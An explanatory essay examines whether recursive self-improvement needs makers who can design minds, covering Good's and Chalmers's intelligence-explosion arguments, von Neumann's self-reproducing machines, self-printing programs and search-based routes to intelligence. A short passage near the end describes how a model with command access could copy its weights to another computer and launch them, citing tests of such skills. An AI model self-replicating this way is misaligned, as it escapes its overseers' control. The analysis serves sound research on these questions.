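# Does a self-improving AI need a designer who can write AI code? Copying a mind and understanding one

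## The question and the argument it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines produce machines more intelligent than themselves, and those do the same, until the latest are far more intelligent than any human. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, and much later writing on self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) goes back to a few sentences of his. He reasoned that building machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than its builders should be better at building machines.

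The argument has a hidden premise, which is that the builders knew how to design the machine. People can make things without that knowledge. Someone who can't read Hungarian can photocopy a page of it, and the copy will be as good a piece of Hungarian as the original. Suppose the first machine with human intelligence were made in a similar way, by scanning somebody's brain. Its makers would know how to scan and copy, but neither they nor the machine would need to know how to design a mind. The machine's intelligence alone therefore doesn't settle whether it could make something better than itself.

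### The vocabulary

An ordinary e-mail spam filter illustrates most of the terms. Many such filters are neural networks, programs in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Before the network has learned anything, engineers choose its *architecture*, meaning which parts it has and how they connect. They then write the *training code*, a program that sets up the architecture, feeds in messages that users have labelled as spam or not spam, defines the objective (as few mistakes as possible) and applies a learning rule that adjusts the network's *weights* after each mistake. The weights, which no person writes, are the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another.

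*AI code* is a wider term for any program that yields an AI system, either when it runs or through a training run. Today that mostly means training code and the software around a trained network. *Self-modification* means that a system changes its own code, weights or architecture. A spam filter that adjusts its weights whenever its user moves a message out of the junk folder modifies itself in a modest way, without writing code. *Recursive self-improvement* also requires each change to make the system better at finding the next one, which a spam filter's changes don't do.

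There are three broad routes to a capable system. The *design-based route* is to work out how the system should function and write that down, as an engineer does for a bridge. The *search-based route* is to vary candidates and keep whatever scores better. Breeders got from wolves to dachshunds this way, by keeping the puppies they preferred, without knowing about genes. The *copy-based route* is to reproduce something that already exists, either its inner workings or only its behaviour, as with the photocopied page of Hungarian. Real projects mix the routes. For example, people design a neural network's architecture and training code, and a search then finds the weights.

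### Good's argument and Chalmers's clause

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

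Good's definition guarantees that an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion requires it to design machines better than itself. The first ability guarantees the second only if the ultraintelligent machine is something people can design.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, closed the gap in the argument by adding a condition. He argued that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent one that humans can design. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself "if it is itself designed by humans". The next machine can do likewise, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines results.

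Good seems to have assumed that the makers of the first ultraintelligent machine would be its designers. He wrote that people need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both to design such a machine, and he offered a theory of brain function as a contribution. Yet he also expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, whose behaviour his theory would explain only in part. A machine that its makers can explain only in part is already some way from the clean case that Chalmers's clause describes. Good expected all later machines to have ultraintelligent designers, whose principles he declined to guess.

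### What the clause does

A few symbols bring out how much depends on it. Let I(x) be the intelligence of x, and let D(x) be its design capacity, meaning the highest level of intelligence that x can produce in another system. Let H be the humans who make the first machine and M the machine. (Chalmers assumes, as a simplification, that one measure of intelligence applies to every system, and the symbols inherit the assumption.) The argument then runs:

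1. Humans designed M. Nobody can design above their own design capacity, so D(H) ≥ I(M).
2. M is more intelligent than its makers: I(M) > I(H).
3. Greater intelligence brings greater design capacity, so D(M) > D(H).
4. Putting these together, D(M) > D(H) ≥ I(M).

M can therefore produce a system, M₂, above its own level. Since M designed M₂, D(M) ≥ I(M₂), and the same steps apply again with M in the place of the humans. People have to design only the first machine, and each machine then designs the next. The argument works like a proof by mathematical induction, with Chalmers's clause supplying the first case and the repeated steps showing that each case leads to the next.

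For Good's first machine, line 3 follows from his definition of "ultraintelligent", which includes being better at design. Chalmers defines his machine only as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, so he needs a further premise linking intelligence to design capacity.

If the humans copy M from a brain, line 1 is no longer justified, because making M doesn't show that they could have designed it. If the copy is faithful, line 2 fails too, because a copy of a human mind has only human intelligence. Improving the copy a little could restore line 2 by making M more intelligent than its makers and a better designer, so that D(M) > D(H). But the conclusion still wouldn't follow, because nothing would connect D(H) with I(M). M might be a better designer than every human and still be unable to design its own equal.

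To illustrate with made-up numbers, say humans are at level 100 in two possible worlds. In the first, they understand minds so poorly that they can design one only up to level 60, but they know how to copy a mind at level 100. In the second, they have designed a machine at level 105.

| | Humans copy a mind | Humans design a mind |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence of the humans, I(H) | 100 | 100 |
| Design capacity of the humans, D(H) | 60 | at least 105 |
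| Intelligence of the machine, I(M) | 100 | 105 |
| Design capacity of the machine, D(M) | 60 | more than 105 |
| Can the machine design something better than itself? | No | Yes |

The copied mind has its makers' ignorance as well as their talents. If its intelligence is raised to 105 and its design capacity rises in proportion, it can design a mind with an intelligence of up to 63. If design capacity always stays at 60 per cent of intelligence, the mind will never be able to design its equal, however intelligent it becomes.

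Suppose instead that design capacity grows with the square of intelligence, again starting from 60 at level 100. Design capacity then catches up with intelligence at about level 167. A mind at 150 could design minds only up to 135, but a mind at 170 could design one at about 173, smarter than itself. An explosion is then possible, but copying a human mind would not start one. Something other than design would first have to raise the copy from 100 to 167, and whether a copied mind is suited to that kind of improvement is a separate question from whether it can design.

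The failure of the derivation does not prove the conclusion false. The conclusion depends on the inequality D(H) ≥ I(M), and a history of design is only good evidence for it. People who could design a mind at 120 might still copy one at 100 because copying was cheaper, and their copy would be in as strong a position as they were. H is also seldom one person. If ten thousand engineers design a machine, D(H) is the capacity of the whole organisation, and a machine that beats the cleverest engineer may not beat the organisation. Line 3 holds only if M, or as many copies of M as can be run together, out-designs whoever actually built it.

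### Designing and creating

So far D(x) has meant the level that x can reach by design, that is, by working out how a mind should function and writing that down. It could also mean the highest level that x can create by any method at all. Chalmers uses both ideas. His opening passage is about designing machines. His formal analysis defines a quantity G′(x), the highest value of some capacity G that x has the capacity to *create* in another system, and his step-by-step argument refers to a machine's "human or artificial" creator. (A footnote narrows this slightly: he takes creation to involve something more direct than reproduction, variation and natural selection.)

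With the wider meaning, the clause about design is redundant. If people made M by any means, they were able to create something at M's level, so D(H) ≥ I(M) is automatically true. The problem is then in line 3. It is plausible that greater intelligence brings a greater capacity to design minds, but not that it brings a greater capacity to make copies more intelligent than the original. The level of a copy depends on the original, just as a photocopier produces the same page regardless of how clever its operator is.

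Let C be the level of the best mind available for copying. For a maker who can copy or design but do nothing else, the wider capacity is

D_any(x) = max(C, D_design(x)),

whichever of the two is higher. In the example above, with C at 100 and design capacity at 60, the humans have D_any = 100. So does their copy. Suppose that they find an exceptional person at 130 and copy her. The machine is now well above its makers, and at the old rate of 60 per cent it can design up to 78. Its D_any is max(130, 78), or 130, which is exactly what its makers had. It can multiply itself and get no further. Chalmers's own formula rules the case out, since for a capacity to amplify itself he requires G′(x) > G(x), strictly greater, and a maker who can only reproduce its own level has G′(x) = G(x).

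Trained neural networks are an intermediate case. The people who train one could not have written out its weights, so in the strict sense they did not design the finished system, but they did write the training code. If D(x) is the highest level that x can reach by writing AI code, then D(H) ≥ I(M) holds for them, because their code produced M. It has yet to be shown that a more intelligent system writes better training code, but this is much easier to believe than that it makes better copies. The exception is training a system to imitate another, where the imitated system's level may act as a ceiling, much as C does.

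### From one step to an explosion

The derivation yields a sequence in which each machine can make a better one. It does not establish how much better, so the machines could keep improving forever without ever becoming much better than the first.

Chalmers therefore sets out the full argument in three premises. The first is that there will be AI, at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is AI, there will be AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A faithful copy of an ordinary brain would satisfy only the first premise. To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He uses Good's reasoning for the step from AI+ to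 AI++.

For that last step, Chalmers takes the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator and lets δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The argument requires each later machine to exceed its own creator by at least δ. This step relies on the *proportionality thesis*, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

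If δ is read as a ratio, the thesis gives values on the invented scale that rise by 5 per cent each generation, to 105, then 110.25, then about 115.8. A hundredfold increase takes 95 generations. Chalmers points out that the thesis only needs to hold for some class of systems that can keep producing members of the same class, and only for a limited number of generations, such as a hundred.

He also lists ways in which it may fail:

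- There may be upper limits to intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just brought human beings close to one.
- Returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent. Followed through, that series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point: from level 100 it creeps towards 121 and stays there, although every machine in it improves on its maker.
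- Intelligence may not correlate well with design capacity. More intelligent systems need not be better designers.

Elsewhere in the article he adds "failure of takeoff", the possibility that higher intelligence exists but humans are not at a point from which they can create it. The humans with a design capacity of 60 are in this position. Part of his answer is that people probably have the capacity to emulate brains and then improve on the result. Emulation alone would not be enough, for the reason just given about copies, so this part of his answer depends on the improvement.

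Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of the mathematician Alan Turing. He argues that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human seems relatively small, yet Turing was able to design a computer and the average human would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, and cannot show that the same rate holds through long chains of improvement. He also objects that the argument conflates design capacity with intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far less able to design a computer. Thorstad adds that Turing's machines had no obvious design capacity of their own.

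Conflating intelligence with design capacity matters most here, because line 3 of the derivation also depends on the link between them. If D depends on what somebody has learned about minds and machines as well as on how clever they are, then we can infer rather little about D(M) from I(M), whether people designed the machine or copied it.

Thorstad argues more broadly that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a circuit between 1971 and 2014, but only by spending vastly more, as the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. These figures describe human researchers, who did not become more intelligent with each discovery, so they are not a direct test of what happens when the researchers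 improve too. Thorstad replies that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who works on it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the difficulty or the ability would rise faster. His figures count against a long intelligence explosion, but they have little bearing on whether a machine can improve on itself once.

Whether the makers could have designed what they made is a better-defined question than how fast an explosion would go, because it depends less on the choice of scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Steady growth of 5 per cent on the first measure becomes a series of equal steps on a logarithmic one, each a smaller percentage increase than the last. He answers that the measure has to fit the intuitive idea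 of intelligence reasonably well. The inequality D(M) > D(H) ≥ I(M) involves only order, so it holds under any rescaling that keeps the order.

Two years of discussion settled little about the thesis. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He mildly regretted that none had focused on the thesis, and said that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had come closest to addressing it, objecting that ever-smaller increases reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each increase to be at least δ, though he accepted that one may doubt whether such increases will continue.

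He also passed on a parody that a teacher had put to him at Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" must follow, though nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to teach a superteacher in the first place, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, and that the brain's capacity may set limits. Teaching also produces able minds without designing them. The teacher works on a brain that the pupil's genes supplied, so the parody is closer to the case of the copied machine than to that of the machine people designed.

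### Three abilities that people run together

Three claims about who must be able to do what often get tangled up in discussions of self-improving AI:

- The human maker must be able to write AI code.
- The system must be able to write AI code.
- The system must understand its own design.

Being able to write AI code, being able to make something that can write it, and understanding how that ability works are different things. The author of a chess program has written AI code, but the program cannot write any. If a laboratory scanned the brain of a machine-learning engineer and ran a faithful copy, the copy could write whatever training code the engineer can, even if nobody in the laboratory could write a line of it. The engineer herself does not know how her neurons produce this ability.

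The derivation requires less than any of these claims suggests. A maker who can write AI code good enough to yield M satisfies D(H) ≥ I(M), but other kinds of know-how might satisfy it too. When systems are made by writing code, M's ability to write AI code is close to what D(M) measures. In a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the notion of intelligence, Chalmers proposes programming ability as a candidate for the capacity that amplifies itself. The inequalities don't require M to understand its own design. M could write M₂ from scratch, on principles unrelated to how M itself works. One of the commentators, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, held that designing a system above human level requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning could all succeed without it.

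The idea of a *seed AI* combines the ability to write AI code with an understanding of one's own code. In *Re: seed AI*, a message to a mailing list, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) stood by his claim to have invented the term, which he used for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. His correspondent, Rob Harris, then asked what it would mean for a program to understand anything. Yudkowsky referred him to a design document's section on representing, noticing, understanding and inventing.

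Three years later Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, defined a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. He explained the value of self-understanding by comparison with evolution, which cannot easily make two changes that help together but harm separately. The genetic code, for instance, uses 64 three-letter codons to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are redundant. Evolution has not reassigned a spare codon to a new amino acid, because that would wreck the organism unless millions of other changes across the genome happened at the same moment. A planner who understands how the parts depend on one another can make such changes together. So a mind that understood its own design could, on Yudkowsky's account, reach improvements that blind variation would never find.

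He wrote that a seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because the arrangement helps only once there is some intelligence for it to use. While the AI is weak, it will understand only small parts of itself and will have to work on those, against clear measures of performance that the programmers supply. The encyclopaedia entry on the forum LessWrong describes a bolder version, in which the system rewrites its own source code without human intervention, starting from minimal intelligence and passing human level after many rounds. In the entry's revision history, Trenor's *Seed AI* lists as one requirement that the AI understand the purpose, syntax and architecture of its own source code. According to an early draft there, any sufficiently intelligent being could work out how to improve itself recursively, but this may be much harder for neural networks than for a system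 built for self-modification from the start.

Yudkowsky's seed AI also has human designers who planned its parts to fit together, though his definition doesn't say so explicitly. A brain emulation would have had no such designers. Its literal source code would be the simulator, a program that updates model neurons according to fixed rules. The simulator's programmers might understand that program perfectly, and could rewrite every line to make it run faster, but still know nothing about why the person they were simulating is good at chess.

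## How a system can reproduce itself without understanding itself

Copying a thing doesn't require knowing how it works, even when a machine copies itself. The mathematician John von Neumann showed this in the late 1940s with an outline design for a machine that builds a duplicate of itself from loose parts. The fullest account is in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death.

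### Von Neumann's machine

The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of simple parts: rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut, and a few logic elements. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. Von Neumann took the parts for granted, because he wanted to know how to organise them. Let φ(X) stand for a description of a machine X, in the form of a chain of girders that spells out the steps for building X in a code of ones and zeros. The machine has three working units:

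- The *constructor*, A, takes any description φ(X) and builds X from the loose parts.
- The *copier*, B, takes any description and turns it into two identical ones. It duplicates the chain girder by girder, whatever the code means.
- The *controller*, C, switches A and B on in the right order.

The last ingredient is a description of all three units, φ(A + B + C). Reproduction then goes as follows:

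1. The machine starts as (A + B + C) with φ(A + B + C) attached.
2. C switches on B, which makes two copies of the description out of one.
3. C switches on A, which follows one copy and builds a new A + B + C, using up that copy on the way.
4. C ties the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

The offspring is exactly what the parent was at the start. The parent no longer has a description, so it cannot reproduce again, but Burks points out that making a third copy in step 2 would solve that.

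Von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any X, and only afterwards chose A + B + C as the X. This was his answer to the apparent circularity of having C handle a description that includes C. None of the three can reproduce itself alone.

The description can also cover another device, D, which plays no part in reproduction. If D is a chess computer, the machine will build one in every generation, although the constructor only has to recognise parts and join them. The constructor's designer has to know a lot about assembly, but does not need to know chess if somebody else supplies the description of D.

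### One description, two uses

If the machine contained a complete plan of itself, that plan would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) describes the same difficulty for the cell as a self-replicating factory.

Von Neumann's later version of the machine cannot contain a cell-by-cell description of itself, however large it is. The machine occupies a grid of square cells, each in one of a fixed set of states. The description lists the state of every cell in the machine, with punctuation between the entries, and takes up at least 2n + 12 cells for a machine of n cells. A machine of 1,000 cells needs a description of at least 2,012 cells, which will not fit inside it. Enlarging the machine to 3,012 cells to make room raises the minimum to 6,036.

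Copying ends the regress because the description then has to cover only A, B and C, not itself. The offspring still needs a description, so B duplicates the parent's. B needs no plan of the description because it works from the description itself, and a copier of fixed size can duplicate a description of any length. The machine has to both follow the description and copy it, because offspring built without a copy could not reproduce, and copying alone would produce only more descriptions.

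Von Neumann also considered a machine that copies itself directly, without a description. His main objection was practical. To find out what state a working part is in, the copier has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. That may set off other parts and change the original during the inspection, whereas a description stays inert. He also suspected that a machine deriving its description from an inspection of itself would run into logical paradoxes, but he gave no proof. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of the field, accepts as a second solution a machine that copies itself without ever having a separate complete description. Reproduction from a description therefore requires the double use, but other kinds of reproduction may not.

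Living cells reproduce from a description, and *The Algorithmic Origins of Life* (2012) draws the parallel between von Neumann's chain and DNA. When a cell copies its DNA, enzymes match each chemical letter with its partner, and they do this equally well for a vital gene, a harmful mutation or a stretch with no function. Other machinery in the cell follows the genes as instructions for making proteins. People had children long before anyone knew about this process. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared his description to a gene and his copier to the duplication of genetic material. He added that a natural gene probably contains only general cues and not a complete description. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA five years after the lecture.

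### A program that prints itself

The same trick works in software, and even in English. Consider this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it will print the instruction itself, complete with quotation marks. Here is a version in the programming language Python:

```
d = ['print("d =", d)', 'for line in d: print(line)']
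print("d =", d)
for line in d: print(line)
```

Line 1 stores a list, d, whose two items are the text of line 2 and the text of line 3. Line 2 prints "d =" and then the list with its brackets and quotation marks, which reproduces line 1. Line 3 prints each item without its quotation marks, which reproduces lines 2 and 3. The output is a copy of the whole program, and running it produces another copy.

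In von Neumann's terms, d is the description, line 2 is the copier, line 3 is the constructor, and the order in which Python executes the lines serves as the controller. The list contains the text of lines 2 and 3 but not of line 1, just as φ(A + B + C) describes A, B and C but not itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches a similar one-line program to von Neumann's units in much the same way.

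A passenger like the chess computer is easy to add. If we add a third item, 'answer = 6 * 7', to the list and leave the other lines alone, the output will have a fourth line that does this multiplication, and so will every later generation. The copying lines work the same way whatever the new line calculates.

A program can do more with its own text than print it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that whatever a program can compute from the text of programs in general, some program can compute from its own text. For instance, a program could count its own letters or look for its own spelling mistakes. Formally, this *recursion theorem* says that for any procedure f that turns every program into some program, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f(x) is a program that prints x, then e prints its own text.

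Access to its own text gives a program little information about itself. It can use the text to count its own letters, or to simulate itself for a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that sustained self-improvement requires a program that can simulate itself, evaluate the result and make changes. They acknowledge that Kleene's theorem shows only that such programs can exist, not that any present language model works like one. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that there is no general method for working out from a program's text what the program will do, although particular programs can be simple enough to analyse.

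### Must a maker be more complex than what it makes?

Animals and plants have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have often become more complicated. Yet von Neumann noticed that it can also seem obvious that when machines build other machines, each generation should be simpler than the last. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and it seems that any machine that builds another must contain a full description of the product as well as the equipment for building it.

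The constructor and the copier each fit the first answer on their own. A can build something larger than itself, but only from a description as complex as the product. B turns one description into two, and two copies of a thing are no more sophisticated than one. The combination does not fit that answer, because a parent consisting of A + B + C and a description of A + B + C + D produces a child that has all of this plus a working D, and so has more parts than its parent.

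A weaker form of the intuition is true, because the parent's description already contained the plan for D. One modern measure of complexity, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By this measure, a machine that runs without chance or outside input can't produce anything much more complex than itself, since "start this machine and wait so many steps" is already a short recipe for whatever it produces. But the measure is a poor guide to ability. A long string of random digits counts as highly complex, while a short program that learned chess by playing against itself would gain a great deal of skill but hardly any complexity. By "complication", von Neumann meant "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to skill.

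Random errors are one source of new information, and their effect depends on where they occur:

| Where the change occurs | What happens |
|---|---|
| In the parent's working A, B or C | The parent usually fails to reproduce fully |
| In the parent's working D | The offspring gets a normal D, built from the unchanged description |
| In the description of A, B or C | The offspring is usually sterile |
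| In the description of D | The offspring has an altered D, and so do its descendants |

The Python program behaves the same way. Changing 6 * 7 to 6 * 8 only in the fourth line has no effect on the next generation, but making the same change in the list alters every later generation. The copier duplicates harmful and useful changes alike, so a lineage improves only if something else, such as natural selection, favours the useful ones.

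Von Neumann wanted self-reproduction to include this ability to pass on changes. Otherwise a growing crystal would count, because it repeats its own pattern. He considered that kind of reproduction trivial, according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*.

He concluded that automata below some threshold of complexity can make only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can make others at least as complex. The process may then become "explosive", with each automaton producing more capable ones. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, given elementary parts like his, but said he had no good estimate.

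Von Neumann's claim that there is a threshold of complexity at which decline stops is much less secure than his design for a self-reproducing machine. He admitted that he could neither define complication nor measure it. His construction shows that a maker need not be more complex than its product, which is evidence against a universal rule of decline, but it does not locate the threshold. Reproduction alone may also need much less machinery than he used. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) notes that the computer scientist Christopher Langton later showed that a self-reproducing pattern need not be able to build anything else. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) interprets von Neumann as seeking the simplest machine capable of open-ended evolution, which is a more demanding standard than copying.

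Von Neumann's automata need no intelligence and can acquire new abilities through unplanned changes. His "explosive" process therefore differs from Good's similar-sounding intelligence explosion, in which a machine designs its successor. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the two side by side in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. For Yampolskiy, the field's fundamental open problem was still whether a system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself.

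### Copying a trained model

The weights of a trained neural network are easier to copy than any of these machines. They are numbers in a file, which a person can duplicate with a computer's copy command without knowing what a neural network is. Von Neumann's scheme required somebody to write the first description, whereas training produces the weights without anyone writing them.

The file cannot copy itself, because copying any file depends on an operating system that is not part of the file, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Weights also do nothing until other software loads them onto suitable hardware. A model with permission to issue commands could start the copying, but to get a second copy running it would have to obtain another computer, move the files there and launch the software. None of these steps requires knowing what any individual weight does. The UK's AI Security Institute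 tested leading models in the third quarter of 2025 and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models are improving at several of the skills needed, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

The new copy has the same weights and so the same abilities, including the ability to design. Many copies working together may get more done than one, but that gain comes from extra hardware. Yampolskiy does not count such gains as recursive self-improvement, because a system that buys more memory may perform better without becoming better at improving itself. He would count it if the system engineered a faster kind of memory.

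Changing the weights can make a model better or worse, and the copy command will duplicate either version. Finding a change that helps requires an understanding of the network or a way to test many changes and keep the ones that work.

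## How search can produce a mind that no one knew how to program

Natural selection tests changes and keeps the ones that work, and over a few billion years it produced human intelligence. Nobody programmed the human brain or had a theory of how one should work, so a mind can be made without anyone knowing how to write one.

Chalmers and others draw the stronger conclusion that people can do the same fairly soon. Chalmers's evolutionary argument has two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments for the second premise. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers should be able to solve it by some method. The second is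 that people could repeat the process by running artificial evolution on fast computers until something comparable emerges. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve.

### Whether evolution was lucky

Even if only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would look back at their history and find that evolution had succeeded. They would find the same if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. The fact that intelligence evolved on their planet therefore doesn't tell them how likely it was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

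The objection weakens the inference that a similar search would succeed again, but even one success in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets is enough to show that a mind can arise without a programmer.

How much it affects that inference depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if tails, a thousand. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails, so heads is now a hundred times likelier than tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses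 with more people in them. This makes tails a hundred times likelier before you look at the room number, so the two effects cancel out and heads and tails are equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be vastly more beings in our position. Hardly any evidence from biology could outweigh this support, which some people will take as a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance that infinitely many observers like us exist should become certain that they do. Chalmers was nonetheless fairly sympathetic to the assumption in his reply to Shulman and Bostrom.

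On the self-sampling assumption alone, our own existence is almost no evidence about how likely evolution is to produce intelligence, so we need evidence that we could have failed to observe. Intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors is one example. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and resembled a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use separately from us. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We could have existed without any of this happening, so it is ordinary evidence that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's is not very hard.

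In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read these cases. First, human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. Second, there may be a hard step between the level of crows, octopuses and chimpanzees and our own. Third, the wormlike ancestor may by luck have had an unusually extensible kind of brain, which all its descendants inherited. We can't tell which reading is right from the absence of a second human-level species, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving, and humans have already driven many species to extinction.

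The timing of evolution provides evidence in both directions. Intelligence took more than 4 billion years to appear on a planet that will stay habitable for perhaps 5.5 billion. The physicist Brandon Carter concluded from the closeness of these figures that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and so is rare. If it typically took far less time, it should have appeared much earlier on Earth. If it typically takes far longer, it will appear on few planets, but on those it will still appear before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

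But the same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there can have been. Call a step hard if its expected wait is longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*, so among planets that succeed, the share that do so in the first 80 per cent of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. The Earth finished at about that point, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. The share is 51 per cent for three hard steps, 21 per cent for seven, and about 1 per cent for twenty. On this model, a long series of hard steps is unlikely, although there could have been a few, each arbitrarily improbable. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'.

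They conclude that, on the self-sampling assumption, the evidence gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support. Chalmers agreed that the octopus is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but he relied less on the evolutionary argument than on brain emulation. Another critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, had suggested that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. Chalmers replied that artificial evolution only needs to be similar to natural evolution in the relevant ways, and could reach intelligence by quite a different route.

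Evidence from machines avoids the selection effect, because we would exist whether or not any program had learned to translate French. If one does learn, that is evidence about how hard the task was.

### The chess player and the child

In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published a paper called *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, in which he asked more broadly whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. Proponents of a traditional argument for the existence of God take it as obvious that no machine can. Ashby argued that a machine can, provided its designer enables it to use information from its own experience, so that part of the design comes from its environment.

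In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) thought that a machine built to select good answers could do more selecting than its designer did. He compared the opposite view to a medieval engineer's certainty that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. A man shovelling coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Ashby thought that selection could work in two stages as well. Someone who needs a plumber and knows of only two, Brown and Green, makes a choice worth one bit of information when he picks Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, a choice worth 15.6 bits (2 to the power of 15.6 is about 50,000). She could do this only because somebody had compiled a directory, and a learning machine likewise needs a source for whatever its designer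 did not supply.

Ashby had also built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four connected electrical units, each with a needle, and a bystander could set the connections any way he liked. If the needles did not settle at the centre, the machine tried new settings from a stock of about 300,000 random ones until they did. Ashby had specified what counted as success without foreseeing which settings would achieve it.

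Turing had a similar idea. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif, 2018) quotes a 1946 letter in which Turing told Ashby that a digital computer could try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them in the way Ashby described. The machine would need only a suitable set of instructions, not a new design.

Four years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered how to program a computer to pass for a human being in conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate might finish in fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that something like it would be easy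 to program.

Nobody could expect to get the child machine right on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the structure of the machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

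The education was also a search, for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher. Turing wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Earlier in the paper, he had explicitly allowed for machines that engineers built largely by experiment and whose operation they couldn't satisfactorily describe. Turing taught a simple child machine a few things himself, but he considered his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

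### How training finds the weights

Neural networks follow Turing's plan of a fairly simple starting program and a long education. A typical training run goes like this:

1. The program sets the weights to small random numbers.
2. It feeds an example into the network, which produces a prediction.
3. It computes the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is.
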